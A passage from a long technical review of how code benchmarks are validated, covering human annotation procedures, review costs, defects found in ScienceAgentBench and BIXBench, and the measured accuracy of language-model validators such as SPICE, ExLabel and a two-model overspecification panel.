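*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance, extends this kind of task to seven other languages, including Java, Go and Rust. The team hired 68 outside annotators, each with at least two years' experience in the relevant language, and gave them an hour's training. Two annotators labelled each task separately, then reviewed each other's labels and agreed on a final one. Fourteen of the company's engineers wrote reference answers and required the labels for each language to be at least 80% accurate.

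The scale runs the opposite way from OpenAI's, so 3 is the best score. The team kept a task only if it had no serious problem and scored 2 or 3 on both the clarity of the issue and the coverage of the tests. This reduced 2,456 candidates to 1,632. Of the tasks without a serious problem, 662 scored low on tests and only 122 scored low on clarity. OpenAI's reviewers had also objected to tests more often than to text. Benchmark builders with little time for review should therefore probably spend more of it on the tests than on the wording.

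An accuracy threshold of 80% still allows one label in five to be wrong, or about 490 labels if the errors were spread evenly over the 2,456 candidates. Agreement between the annotators is only limited evidence that a label is correct. The counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* imply that the two annotators agreed about the tests on 2,123 tasks (about 86%), but the rereading removed 384 of these, again mainly because of exact error messages.

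### IFCodeBench: a model filters before people review

Huang and colleagues reviewed constraints directly when they built IFCodeBench. Their rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria:

- The constraints don't conflict with the task or with each other.
- None of them is redundant.
- Each one is verifiable.
- The reference solution meets them all.

Two further criteria, scored from 1 to 3, compare the reference solution with one written without the constraints. "Transformation" measures how much the code changed, and "value" measures whether the change was worthwhile. In one example of low value, the constrained solution replaces a call to `len` with a recursive function that counts the characters in a string. A solution scores high if it shows a different way of thinking, even if it is no better than the original. This standard suits teaching material, but a high score is little evidence that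 developers would ask for the constraint.

Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model, applied the rubric first. Human annotators then applied it to the candidates that passed, leaving 530 problems. Seed-1.6 was also the default model for generating the problems, so it may have approved its own mistakes. The annotators could correct those approvals, but they never saw the candidates the model had rejected.

People who review only the candidates a model passed can't discover the sound ones it rejected. Suppose that 1,000 of 2,000 candidates are sound, and the model passes 700 of them along with 100 defective ones. Accurate reviewers would remove the 100 and confirm the 700, but they wouldn't know that the filter had discarded 300 sound candidates. Random losses would only waste effort. But a filter may consistently reject one kind of constraint, as CIFE's may have done when it removed the docstring rule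 from the Flask task as not objectively checkable. The benchmark would then never test that kind of requirement.

The solution is to show reviewers some of the rejected candidates, mixed with the others and without the model's verdict. If they find that 20 of 100 randomly chosen rejected candidates are sound, then probably between 13% and 29% of the filter's rejections are wrong. That range is narrow enough to decide whether the filter needs repair.

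The paper gives two versions of the filter's threshold. According to the main text, only candidates with a value of 3 went to the annotators, but according to the appendix, a 2 was enough, although the final set still required a 3. Under the appendix's version, but not the main text's, annotators could rescue a good candidate that the model had scored slightly too low. Huang and colleagues don't report how many candidates each stage rejected, how many annotators took part or how often they agreed, so readers can't estimate the error rate of either the filter or the annotators.

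### What review costs

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that human review takes about $100 and 1.05 person-hours per task. Both figures come from Oliva and colleagues, but they describe different campaigns. The $100 is an estimate for SWE-bench Verified, where they estimate that reviewing 1,699 tasks took 2,265 hours and over $170,000. This is 1.33 hours per task for three labels, at about $75 an hour. Only 500 of the tasks went into the benchmark, so the review cost about $340 per included task.

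The figure of 1.05 hours per task comes from the team's attempt to repeat OpenAI's procedure on another dataset. Seven software-engineering researchers spent 882 hours labelling 840 tasks. Two people labelled each task, so a single label took about half an hour, as it did in OpenAI's campaign.

Despite that effort, the researchers' ratings were not very reliable. Their weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for clarity and from about zero to 0.39 for tests, well below their minimum of 0.67. They met at least once a week to discuss conflicts, and everyone reported burnout. Knowledge of the project seemed to help. They agreed most about tests in the first week, when many tasks came from a project they had already discussed in depth, and least in a week with tasks from SQLGlot, which they knew poorly. Oliva and colleagues used these results to argue for their own automated tool, but OpenAI's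 much larger team had similarly low agreement.

A constraint on a short function should be much cheaper to review, because the reviewer has no large project to learn. If each judgement took two minutes, three people could each review CIFE's roughly 7,000 constraints in a total of 700 hours, which would cost $52,500 at the same hourly rate. Two minutes is a guess, and it leaves no time to test a checker. Benchmarks that reuse constraints from a short list can avoid most of this cost. Reviewers need to examine the wording and checker of each of VeriCode's 30 constraints carefully only once. After that, they just judge whether each constraint fits the task.

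### Defects that experts missed in ScienceAgentBench

Reviewers who are experts in the subject can still miss defects. ScienceAgentBench has 102 data-analysis tasks from fields such as computational biology and geoscience. Its creators and nine subject experts reviewed the tasks over several rounds. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, then audited the tasks with a system called BenchGuard, and ScienceAgentBench's creators confirmed 12 defects.

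One instruction tells the model to analyse the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`, so a model that follows the instruction analyses different data from the reference. Another task asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure. The grading script searches the answer for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so a list in the requested format fails.

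A reviewer needs little scientific knowledge to spot either defect, but has to compare the instruction with the script. The request for SMILES is reasonable on its own, and so is a script that looks for the right drugs. A reviewer who approves each separately can miss that they contradict each other.

BenchGuard puts the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the environment settings into a single prompt. A language model first works out what the task asks for, then checks the solution and the script against it line by line. It looks next for information that the instruction omits and a solver couldn't find in the files, such as a statistical threshold. It then checks the environment, merges findings that a single fix would resolve and separates those that need different fixes. Every finding must cite evidence from the files, and a person decides whether it is right.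 Ordinary programs also run some fixed checks.

Seven of the 12 confirmed defects were in the instructions, four in the reference solutions and one in a grading script. The total number of defects in the benchmark is unknown, because nobody has searched it exhaustively by other means.

### Comparing BenchGuard with expert revisions

Tu and colleagues also ran BenchGuard on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had independently re-reviewed these tasks and revised 17 of them, fixing 24 issues. Several of the paper's authors work at Phylo, which published the re-reviewed set. The team used five models from 2025 and 2026. Between them, the models exactly identified 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%). The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 (54.2%).

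The trade-off between acting on a single objection and requiring a majority also applies to models. Requiring at least three of the five models to agree would have reduced the number of issues found to 11. Accepting a report from any one model meant reading 383 findings, although running all five cost less than $15.

Of those findings, 272 did not even partly match any of the experts' revisions, yet some appear to be right. One task asks for all genes whose activity differs significantly between two conditions, but the reference solution first discards two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models reported this, but the experts did not. Treating the experts' list as complete would mean counting all five reports as false flags.

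Tu and colleagues reviewed all 272 unmatched findings in under an hour. They considered 24 to be strong signs of a real inconsistency, and removing duplicates left five problems. The rest included minor clarifications, warnings about scoring, and choices on which scientists could reasonably differ. Treating all the unmatched findings as discoveries would therefore be a bigger mistake than treating them all as errors.

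The experts could also be too strict. They revised one question to require a decimal proportion instead of a percentage, although the benchmark's LLM judge already accepted both.

### Why knowledge can hide a defect

Tu and colleagues suggest that the person who wrote the solution to the gene task knew why the two samples had to be removed, and so didn't notice the omission. They attribute many such defects to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining what someone else doesn't know. An expert reviewer can make the same mistake by silently filling a gap in the text with what any specialist would do. The reviewer then rates the text as clear, although a model could make another reasonable choice and fail.

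The experience of Oliva and colleagues suggests that people who know a project well can tell whether its tests cover the right behaviour. However, they may be poor judges of whether its instructions are complete. It therefore makes sense to pair a specialist with a competent programmer from outside the project, and to have the outsider judge the instructions.

Reviewers who have seen the reference solution can also anchor on it and read the task as requiring that answer. OpenAI's procedure made this more likely because its reviewers opened the developers' solution before judging whether the issue was clear. The instructions reminded them that the engineer attempting the issue wouldn't have the solution, but a known answer is hard to set aside. Nobody has tested how much this order affected the ratings. Anchoring would help explain why reviewers accepted so many tests that required error messages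 the issue didn't state, since they had already seen those messages in the solution.

In the Flask task, a reviewer who has seen a reference solution return status 404 for a missing product may likewise overlook how vague "gracefully" is.

### A better order for review

Builders can reduce anchoring by splitting the review form in two. Reviewers first see only the task text with its constraints, which is all the tested model will get. They record what each constraint requires and whether anything is unclear. The form locks those answers before showing the reference solution and the checker. If a constraint seemed ambiguous at first and obvious later, the text is probably missing a detail that appears only in the solution.

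Before the second stage, at least one reviewer should write a solution from the text alone. If it passes the functional tests but fails a constraint's checker, the reviewer has either broken the constraint or found a fault in the checker or the wording. OpenAI's procedure had no such step, and many of the fixes would have taken longer to write than the half hour a label required. Writing a short function might take ten minutes. Builders can also have several models write solutions and ask reviewers to examine only those that fail.

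Tu and colleagues have some evidence that alternative solutions help find defects. When they added programs written by an AI agent to BenchGuard's prompt for ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5.4 found 10 of the 12 confirmed defects instead of 7, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 instead of 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 7. On BIXBench, where they added only summaries of the agents' work, two of the five models found fewer issues than without them. Reviewers should therefore look at the code itself.

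In the second stage, reviewers should trace each condition in the checker back to the task, as Yin and colleagues recommend for graders, and find the lines of the reference solution that satisfy each constraint. This would have exposed the SMILES contradiction, because nothing in the instruction asks for drug names.

Reviewers should submit their labels and reasons before they talk to each other. When they agree on a final label, as in Multi-SWE-bench, nobody can tell from that label how often they disagreed, and a reviewer who was right may have given way to a more confident colleague. OpenAI published its reviewers' individual labels, so other researchers could later measure the reviewers' agreement and look for defects in the tasks that all three had passed.

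Discussion is still useful for repairing items, as long as the builders keep the original labels and note why any reviewer changed their mind. If a reviewer withdraws an objection because a colleague explained what the constraint means, the builders should add that explanation to the task text.

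## Language models as validators: measured accuracy and typical errors

Because OpenAI published its reviewers' individual labels, other researchers could test whether language models reach the same verdicts. A model can review a SWE-bench task for a few cents or less, compared with about $100 for three developers. But accuracy varies widely with the model and the question, and some published figures overstate it.

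### Agreement with the majority of reviewers

SPICE, the tool that Oliva and colleagues built after their own labelling campaign, asks a model OpenAI's two questions, whether the issue is clear and whether the tests would accept reasonable solutions. The model judges clarity by reading the issue with a checklist based on the reasons OpenAI's reviewers wrote down. To judge the tests, it also gets the developers' fix and a condensed map of the project's code. SPICE asks each question three times, takes the majority answer, and costs about half a cent per task.

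SPICE's accuracy was measured against the majority of OpenAI's reviewers on 110 tasks. It reached 87.3% on clarity with GPT-4o-mini and 68.5% on tests with DeepSeek's R1, the best model there. GPT-4o-mini reached only 41.8% on tests.

Even GPT-4o-mini's 87.3% accuracy on issue clarity may be no better than approving every issue. OpenAI's counts, combined with the reviewers' measured agreement, imply that a majority of reviewers found the issue unclear in only about 12% to 14% of tasks. On a random sample, a validator that called every issue clear would therefore score 86% to 88%. Approving all the tests would score about 59% to 65%, because majorities objected to tests more often. The 110 tasks weren't a random sample (most projects contributed ten each), so the comparison is rough, but the clarity figure is little evidence that GPT-4o-mini can find an unclear issue.

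Members of the labelling team also read 48 of SPICE's verdicts and the reasons for them. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts on clarity but only 60% of those on tests, where SPICE tended to reject simple but valid tests. They saw SPICE's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

In this check, SPICE's three runs agreed moderately well (an alpha of 0.45) on items where the team accepted its verdict on the tests, but no better than chance on items where the team rejected it. Builders who run a validator several times could therefore send the items with inconsistent runs to a person first.

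### A filter that misses nine unclear issues in ten

In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) used language models to filter a collection of 32,079 tasks for training coding agents. They compared several prompts on OpenAI's 1,699 labelled tasks and chose one with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.10.

"Unclear" must be the positive class for the filter's precision of 0.83 and recall of 0.10, which means that the filter removes few issues and lets most of the bad ones through. If "clear" were the positive class, the same figures would describe a strict filter that keeps few issues, most of them good. The reported accuracy of 0.65 makes it possible to tell which class is positive. Let u be the share of issues in the positive class. As shares of all issues, the filter misses 0.90u and wrongly flags about 0.02u, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.92u. Setting this equal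 to 0.65 gives a u of 0.38, which matches the 38.3% of tasks in which at least one of OpenAI's reviewers found the issue unclear.

On the 1,699 tasks, the filter would catch about 65 of the 651 unclear issues and discard 13 clear ones. Unclear issues would still affect 36% of the remaining tasks, down from 38%. Badertdinov and colleagues chose the prompt for its precision, but high precision here only means that the filter removes few clear issues. That may suit someone who wants as much training data as possible, but a benchmark builder needs recall. Another of their prompts, rewritten by GPT-5.2, reached a recall of 0.40 with a precision of 0.66.

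The labels make the models look somewhat worse than they are. An issue was labeled unclear if just one of three reviewers objected, so even a validator that matched the majority perfectly would have a recall of only about 30% to 37%. A recall of 10% is still far below that range.

The chosen prompt includes the developers' fix and the tests, which may have made the model a worse validator. The version without them had a recall of 0.24. Perhaps the model rates an issue as clearer when the prompt includes the solution, which would be the same anchoring that may have affected OpenAI's human reviewers.

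According to the paper's text, the final pipeline keeps an issue only if all three of its models approve it. The paper's results for "consensus" probably describe a different rule, which removes an issue only if all three models reject it. They show a recall of 0.06, compared with 0.22 for a single model, whereas removing every issue that any model rejects would catch at least as many defects as any one of them alone. The pipeline removed about 20% of its tasks at this stage, which fits the stricter rule in the text, although some of those tasks may have been removed because they contained sensitive information. If the results do describe a different rule, nobody has reported the recall of the one the pipeline used.

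### Learning from earlier labels

A fixed prompt can't anticipate every kind of defect. ExLabel, the tool in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, collects lessons from tasks that people have already labelled. It works through those tasks one at a time:

1. A model summarizes the task and its tests, then looks up lessons from similar tasks.
2. It predicts a label and gives its reasons.
3. It compares its answer with the human label and reasons, and writes a new lesson about what worked or what it overlooked.
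4. It adds the lesson to a bank, and can also correct or delete old ones.

For a new task, ExLabel retrieves ten lessons by similarity of wording and meaning, and the model uses the three it ranks as most helpful. One lesson is to avoid tests that reject reasonable alternative implementations.

To test ExLabel, the researchers built SWE-TQ from the labels of SWE-bench and Multi-SWE-bench. They kept only tasks on which all the annotators agreed, then removed the labelling errors they found on rereading. The held-out part has 873 tasks for judging clarity and 513 for judging tests. These 513 are the most recent tasks in each collection, so any lessons about tests from the same collection come from older tasks.

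ExLabel wrongly flagged an average of 3.3% of clear issues and 15.1% of adequate tests across three models and both collections. The rate for adequate tests ranged from 6.4% to 30.1%. Recall averaged about 44% for unclear issues and 60% for inadequate tests. The results on tests with GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2026, were as follows:

| Method | Recall, Python | False-flag rate, Python | Recall, other languages | False-flag rate, other languages |
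|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7% | 3% | 13% | 3% |
| SPICE | 89% | 24% | 69% | 48% |
| ExLabel | 93% | 21% | 60% | 30% |

The lessons worked far better than a plain prompt, but on the Python tasks they caught only two more of the 56 defects than SPICE's fixed procedure. Their advantage over SPICE was much larger with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where recall rose from 27% to 75%, though the false-flag rate also rose from 8% to 16%.

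Most of ExLabel's clarity flags were still wrong in the other languages, where only 26 of the 573 issues were unclear. GPT-5.6 Luna with ExLabel flagged 41 issues as unclear and was right about 9.

The cleaning of SWE-TQ may make ExLabel look more accurate than it is. The researchers removed every task whose reviewers had approved a test that checks for an unstated error message, so a tool that has learned to flag all such tests will produce no false positives by doing so on this data.

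ExLabel did as well on Python tests with about 400 labelled tasks, a fifth of the total, as it did with all of them.

### The Spec-Test Coverage Gap study

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, look for a single defect, the overspecified test. They ask the model to imagine that competent developers on the project each write a correct fix after reading the task, without having seen the tests or the original fix. The model then judges whether all of these fixes would pass the tests. It answers on a scale from 1 to 4, and the prompt illustrates each score with an invented example.

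| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour that the task describes | The issue says that clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test checks that the queue is empty. |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | The issue says that 2.5 rounds to 2 instead of 3, and the test also tries −2.5. |
| 3 | One valid choice among several | The issue asks for a clear error, and the test demands an exact message. |
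| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix | The issue says that saving a name with an emoji crashes, and the test calls a private function and expects a question mark. |

Scores of 3 and 4 both count as overspecified, and one unfair requirement is enough for a score in that range. Before scoring, the model must list everything the tests require and mark each requirement as settled by the task, settled by convention, or open. For each open requirement, it must describe a reasonable fix that would fail the tests, or explain why there isn't one. If it finds such a fix, it must give at least a 3, even if most developers would do what the test expects.

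Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each score the task using its text and tests, without access to the project's code or the original fix. The two-model panel uses the lower score, so it flags a task only if both models do.

Aggarwal and Hu assembled 344 tasks, labeled overspecified or sound based on earlier human reviews and public results. For 112 of the 187 overspecified tasks, all three of OpenAI's reviewers had found the issue clear but rejected the tests. The other 75 came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and another team had since repaired them because their tests were too narrow. The 157 sound tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All three reviewers had approved their tests, and at least 90% of the 30 best submissions had solved each task, with code that varied between submissions.

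The researchers developed the prompt on 138 of these tasks and, in advance, set targets of at least 70% for recall and at most 15% for the false-flag rate. They then froze the prompt and ran it once on the other 206 tasks.

| Validator | Overspecified tasks flagged | Sound tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both models must flag | 100 of 112 (89%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| Claude alone | 100 of 112 (89%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
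| GPT alone | 105 of 112 (94%) | 17 of 94 (18%) |

The value of a second model depends on which model comes first. Keeping only the GPT flags that Claude also raised removed 13 false flags, but also 5 correct ones. Using GPT to check Claude's flags changed nothing, because GPT agreed with all of them. Builders can learn which model is better only by testing both on labelled examples, and after that they may not need the weaker one. Both models missed seven overspecified tasks, so no rule for combining their verdicts would have caught them.

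Recall was 97% on the tasks from OpenAI's review but only 78% on those from SWE-bench Pro. Pro tasks come with lists of requirements and interfaces, so they state many of the names and messages that the tests check. A missing detail is presumably harder to spot when so many others are stated.

Some of the four false flags may not be errors. In each case, both models identified a choice that the task leaves open, such as the order of a list or the shape of an array. Nearly every submission happened to match what the test expected, so the task counted as sound. But the study's question was whether a reasonable fix could fail, and one that made a different choice still could.

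These results come from clear cases, and the models did worse on ordinary tasks. Their kappa was 0.82 on the 206 held-out tasks but 0.61 across all of SWE-bench Verified.

### Noise, prompt length and flag rates

Rerunning the same prompt on the 138 development tasks changed the panel's verdict on 6 of them, though recall and the false-flag rate each moved by only one task. A difference of one or two tasks between two prompts is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

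With a one-paragraph prompt that named the four scores without defining them, the models flagged 54 of the 75 overspecified tasks, compared with 61 under the full prompt, and 4 of the 63 sound ones, compared with 2. These results would still have met both targets. Most of the loss came from GPT and from SWE-bench Pro tasks, while Claude lost only about one correct flag. The detailed instructions affected the exact scores more than the flags. Each model gave the same score under both prompts on about two thirds of the tasks, compared with about 90% when it was rerun with the full prompt.

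The short prompt did far better than the ExLabel experiment's plain prompt, which found 7% of inadequate Python tests. The short prompt named the defect to look for, but it also ran on stronger models and left out the developers' fix, so the improvement can't be attributed to wording alone. In one ExLabel example, the model noted that the test's wording matched the developers' fix and treated this as evidence of a good test. Yet when Aggarwal and Hu added the original fix to their full prompt, accuracy didn't measurably change. That prompt's requirement to describe a different fix that would fail may have kept the models from anchoring on the original.

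With the full prompt, the panel flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The true share of overspecified tasks could be higher or lower. The false-flag rate on Pro is unknown because the researchers had no Pro tasks they could safely call sound. Reviewing both benchmarks and the remaining validation tasks cost $94, or about 7 cents per task.

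On average, 31% of the 30 best submissions solved a flagged Verified task, compared with 88% for an unflagged one. Flagged tasks also tend to be harder, but the gap exceeded 50 percentage points at every difficulty level OpenAI's reviewers assigned. Even so, low scores can't show that the failed fixes were correct.

### Loosening the tests and grading old answers again

Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests and regraded existing answers. They collected 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions. Each patch had failed a flagged task's tests for the new behaviour but had broken nothing else, and together the patches covered 108 of the 117 flagged tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests to accept other reasonable fixes. It saw the panel's findings and the original fix, but none of the patches. It had to keep every requirement stated in the task, and it could decline to change anything.

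Each edited set of tests had to meet three conditions: at least one test still failed on the unrepaired code, the original fix passed, and every patch that had solved the task before still solved it. Claude produced valid edits for 93 tasks and declined the other 15. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the looser tests.

But loosening almost any test lets more patches through. As a control, the researchers took 79 tasks that neither model had flagged and made Claude loosen one requirement in each. Of the 417 patches that had failed these tasks, 29% then passed. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120 new passes, and the rate on the other tasks was 8%. The researchers read a few of the patches for each of these five tasks. In four of the tasks, the patches fixed the reported problem but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered, so the original tests probably rejected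 them correctly.

The forced control isn't quite a fair comparison, because Claude got different instructions for the two groups. In a stricter version, Claude got the same prompt for both groups, which left out the panel's findings and allowed it to decline.

| Tasks | Instructions to Claude | Tasks with valid edits | Failed patches that now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Use the panel's findings, may decline | 93 of 108 | 61% |
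| Flagged | No findings, may decline | 82 of 108 | 49% |
| Unflagged | No findings, may decline | 0 of 79 | 0% |
| Unflagged | Must loosen one requirement | 76 of 79 | 29% |

The last two columns for the stricter version show a clean separation, but Claude was also one of the two validators. It loosened none of the 79 unflagged tests, and this result partly repeats its earlier judgments. Borderline cases are missing from this experiment too, because the researchers set aside the 87 tasks that only one validator had flagged and used them to develop the prompt.

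One task shows both the value of the method and its main weakness. It is based on an issue requesting that Pylint, a Python code checker, stop storing data in a particular folder and follow a standard that uses `~/.local/share`. The original test requires a cache folder instead, and none of the 30 submissions passed it. All 30 passed the looser test, which accepts almost any full path that includes the program's name. Some of them had used exactly the folder requested in the issue. But the looser test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports. The three checks ensure that a test still detects the original bug, but they don't show whether it has become too lenient.

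If every newly passing patch counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions would solve 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks, and 28 submissions would change rank. The two tied for first place would fall to third and fourth. These figures are upper limits, since some of the patches are probably wrong in ways the looser tests no longer check.

### Flagging an item and finding its defect

A validator can flag the right item for the wrong reason. Suppose a test requires an error message that the issue never specifies, but the validator flags the item only because the issue omits a version number. Most studies would count this as a success, but adding the version number would not fix the actual defect.

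Park (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, measured how often agents identify known defects in benchmarks. The test set, Task Verification Bench, consists of defects that benchmark developers acknowledged when they released corrected versions. Agents see only the original material and get credit only if they identify the acknowledged defect. Corrected releases can supply many examples. For instance, Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released a repaired version.

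Counting every flag on a defective item as a success overstated recall by up to 54 percentage points. When only flags that identified the root cause counted, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 35% to 60% of the defects, depending on the set of tasks. Park considers that useful for deciding what people should look at first, but far from a fully automated audit. BenchGuard's results on bioinformatics tasks were similar, with an exact-match rate of 54% for the best single model.

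The 89% recall of Aggarwal and Hu's panel also counts flags, whether or not the model's reason was correct. The panel was asked about only one kind of defect, so a flag is less likely to be right by luck, but a model could still object to the wrong line of a test. Claude used the findings to loosen the tests on 93 tasks, and on 86 of them at least one patch that had failed then passed. The findings therefore usually seem to have identified a requirement that was making patches fail.

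Two validators can also disagree because they look for different defects. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether the developers' fix matches the issue. On 644 tasks that SPICE had also reviewed, SPICE flagged 143 and PAIChecker flagged 281, but only 78 tasks were flagged by both. If each tool had flagged the same number of tasks at random, about 62 would have been flagged by both. One task that only PAIChecker flagged has a reference fix that introduces a new bug, a defect that SPICE's questions about clarity and test coverage don't directly address. The low overlap is therefore almost no help in judging which tool is more accurate. Builders who combine validators should first decide which defects each one will check for.

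### Repository access and execution

Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge that their models couldn't see existing project conventions that might settle an apparently open detail, and that this could cause both false flags and misses. But a model with access to the project's code still needs guidance on what to look for. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, both using GPT-5.6 Luna, could read the whole repository but found only 30% and 20% of the inadequate Python tests, respectively, at a higher cost than ExLabel.

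Repository access can even mislead a validator. One Django issue is a request to deprecate a template filter, and its test passes only with the exact wording of the warning. Both agents found other tests in the project that check exact warnings and concluded that this one was normal. Such tests are normal for Django's developers, who write the warning and the test together, but a model given only the issue can't guess the wording.

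Running code can reveal a broken environment or a test that fails at random, which reading cannot reliably show. When a solution looks correct but fails, the validator has to decide whether the solution or the benchmark is at fault. Park found that GPT-5.4 tended to attribute failures to its own code once it could run the tests, while Gemini tended not to. Wrongly attributing a failure to the solution defeats the purpose of running the tests, because a correct solution that fails is the best evidence of an overspecified test.

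Other models err in the opposite direction. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang asked models to decide whether a coding agent's failure was the fault of the agent or the task. They tested three models, each with the text alone, with read-only access, and with a sandbox for running code. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.83, close to the 0.93 between people. Running code didn't help every model equally. The weaker models blamed the task too often and invented plausible excuses for the agent.

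Builders who give a validator a sandbox should therefore evaluate it on both correct solutions that a bad test rejects and wrong solutions that a good test rejects. The validator should have written some of each, since the bias that Park observed might not appear when a model examines someone else's code.

### What carries over to code constraints

The Spec-Test Coverage Gap method should adapt most easily to checkers. A builder can ask the validator whether every answer that meets the constraint as written would pass its checker. For example, if the checker for the Flask rule to handle a missing product "gracefully" required status 404, the validator would have to mark the 404 as open and describe a reasonable answer that fails, such as one that returns a readable error with status 200. The builder could then run that answer through the checker, which is much easier for a short function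 than for a patch to Django.

Recall may be lower than the 89% in the study, because a task with a list of constraints resembles SWE-bench Pro more than an ordinary issue. The method also covers only checkers that are too strict. Finding lenient ones requires a separate question, such as whether any answer could violate the constraint and still pass.

There is much less evidence on how well models judge the wording of a constraint. None of these studies asked a model whether a sentence states one requirement, whether developers would want it, or whether two reviewers could agree on it. CIFE used one model throughout and compared its ratings with experts' ratings, but the experts gave nearly every constraint top marks, so there were few defects to find. The closest evidence comes from Shefa and colleagues' test on space-station requirements, where Claude Opus 4.7 did poorly on the criteria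 that correspond to atomicity and practical relevance.

Results on unclear issues may be partly relevant to vague constraints. However, an issue is usually unclear because it omits information, whereas a constraint such as "use meaningful names" is vague because it leaves room for taste, even though it omits nothing.

Asking the model for a counterexample might work for two of the three criteria. For atomicity, the model could write code that meets only half of the constraint, which is the same test that builders use for splitting. For verifiability, it could write an answer on which two sensible reviewers would disagree, and the builders could show that answer to two people. Nobody has measured how well either prompt works. A counterexample can't test practical relevance, because no piece of code can show that developers don't want a constraint. Giving the model examples of what developers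 have requested might help, but this is also untested.

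## Measuring and reporting how good the validation was

Benchmark builders rarely publish error rates for their own validation, and many don't mention checking their data. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found no mention of quality assurance for 46.0% of them. Another 45.8% had a manual check, 1.2% relied on running code, and 6.4% used other methods, such as relying on download counts.

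Some of the 46% of benchmarks with no reported data check may have had one, because the reviewers counted a check only if they found text describing it. A phrase such as "spot check" was enough to count as a manual check, so a benchmark whose authors read ten items counts the same as one that 93 developers reviewed. The share of benchmarks with manual checks rose from 40% of those published in 2024 to 61% of those published in 2025.

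Even papers that describe human review often leave out what a reader needs to judge it. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers frequently reported how annotators were recruited, their expertise and how much they labelled, but often omitted their training, how they settled disagreements and how much they agreed. The model's extractions matched the final human labels about as well as two people matched each other (an alpha of 0.61, against 0.59), so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single entry.

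### What CIFE's figures imply

CIFE's validation is better documented than most. Two developers independently rated a random sample of its constraints, with mean ratings of 4.87 out of 5 for atomicity, 4.92 for relevance and 4.82 for objectivity. Gunnu and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 between the developers and 0.84 between the developers and GPT-4o-mini. They also describe the model's agreement with people as "85%". They don't give the sample size or the number of constraints that received each rating.

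Without those counts, a high mean can come from very different results. A mean of 4.87 out of 5 results if 13% of the constraints get a 4 and the rest get a 5, so that no constraint scores below 4. The mean is the same if 3.25% get a 1, the score for plainly bundling two requirements, and the rest get a 5. In that case, with seven constraints per task and independent defects, about 21% of tasks would contain at least one bad constraint.

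The mean also limits the possible agreement figures. Kappa is (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), so it depends on the chance agreement, pₑ, as well as the observed agreement, p₀.

If both developers averaged 4.87 for atomicity, at most 13% of each developer's ratings were below 5, because each such rating is at least one point short of 5. At least 87% were therefore 5s. Two people rating at random in those proportions would both give a 5 at least 0.87 × 0.87, or about 76%, of the time, so pₑ is at least about 0.76. A kappa of 0.86 requires exact agreement of at least 0.76 + 0.86 × 0.24, or about 97%. With exact agreement of 85%, kappa could be at most about 0.38.

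| Criterion | Mean rating | Share of 5s, at least | Chance agreement, at least | Exact agreement needed for a kappa of 0.86 | Highest kappa with 85% exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | 4.87 | 87% | 76% | 97% | 0.38 |
| Relevance | 4.92 | 92% | 85% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Objectivity | 4.82 | 82% | 67% | 95% | 0.54 |

Two developers could well agree on 97% of clearly worded constraints, so the kappa of 0.86 is plausible. The 0.84 and the 85%, which both describe the model's agreement with people, are harder to reconcile.

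The calculation assumes that the ratings were whole numbers, that the means and the agreement figures come from the same sample, that "85%" is the share of identical ratings, and that kappa was unweighted. It also assumes that both raters had the same mean, but GPT-4o-mini may have rated more harshly than the developers. That would raise the limit on kappa, but not by enough. If the developers gave a 5 to at least 87% of constraints and the model matched their ratings on 85%, then both gave a 5 to at least 72%. Chance agreement would be at least 0.87 × 0.72, or 63%, and kappa at most 0.60.

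A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, could explain the difference. With quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Suppose the developers gave 3.25% of constraints a 1 and the rest a 5, while the model gave a 1 to the same constraints, a 4 to another 15% of the total, and a 5 to the rest. Exact agreement would be 85%, and the quadratically weighted kappa would be about 0.87. Alternatively, "85%" may be a kappa written loosely as a percentage.

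The figures may therefore be correct, but readers can't tell what they measure. To make that clear, Gunnu and colleagues would need to publish the sample size, the weighting, the definition of "85%", and a table for each criterion showing how often the two raters gave each pair of scores. The sample size matters because kappa depends on very few constraints here. In a sample of 100, one more disagreement would lower it by about 0.04.

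### Agreement when almost every rating is the same

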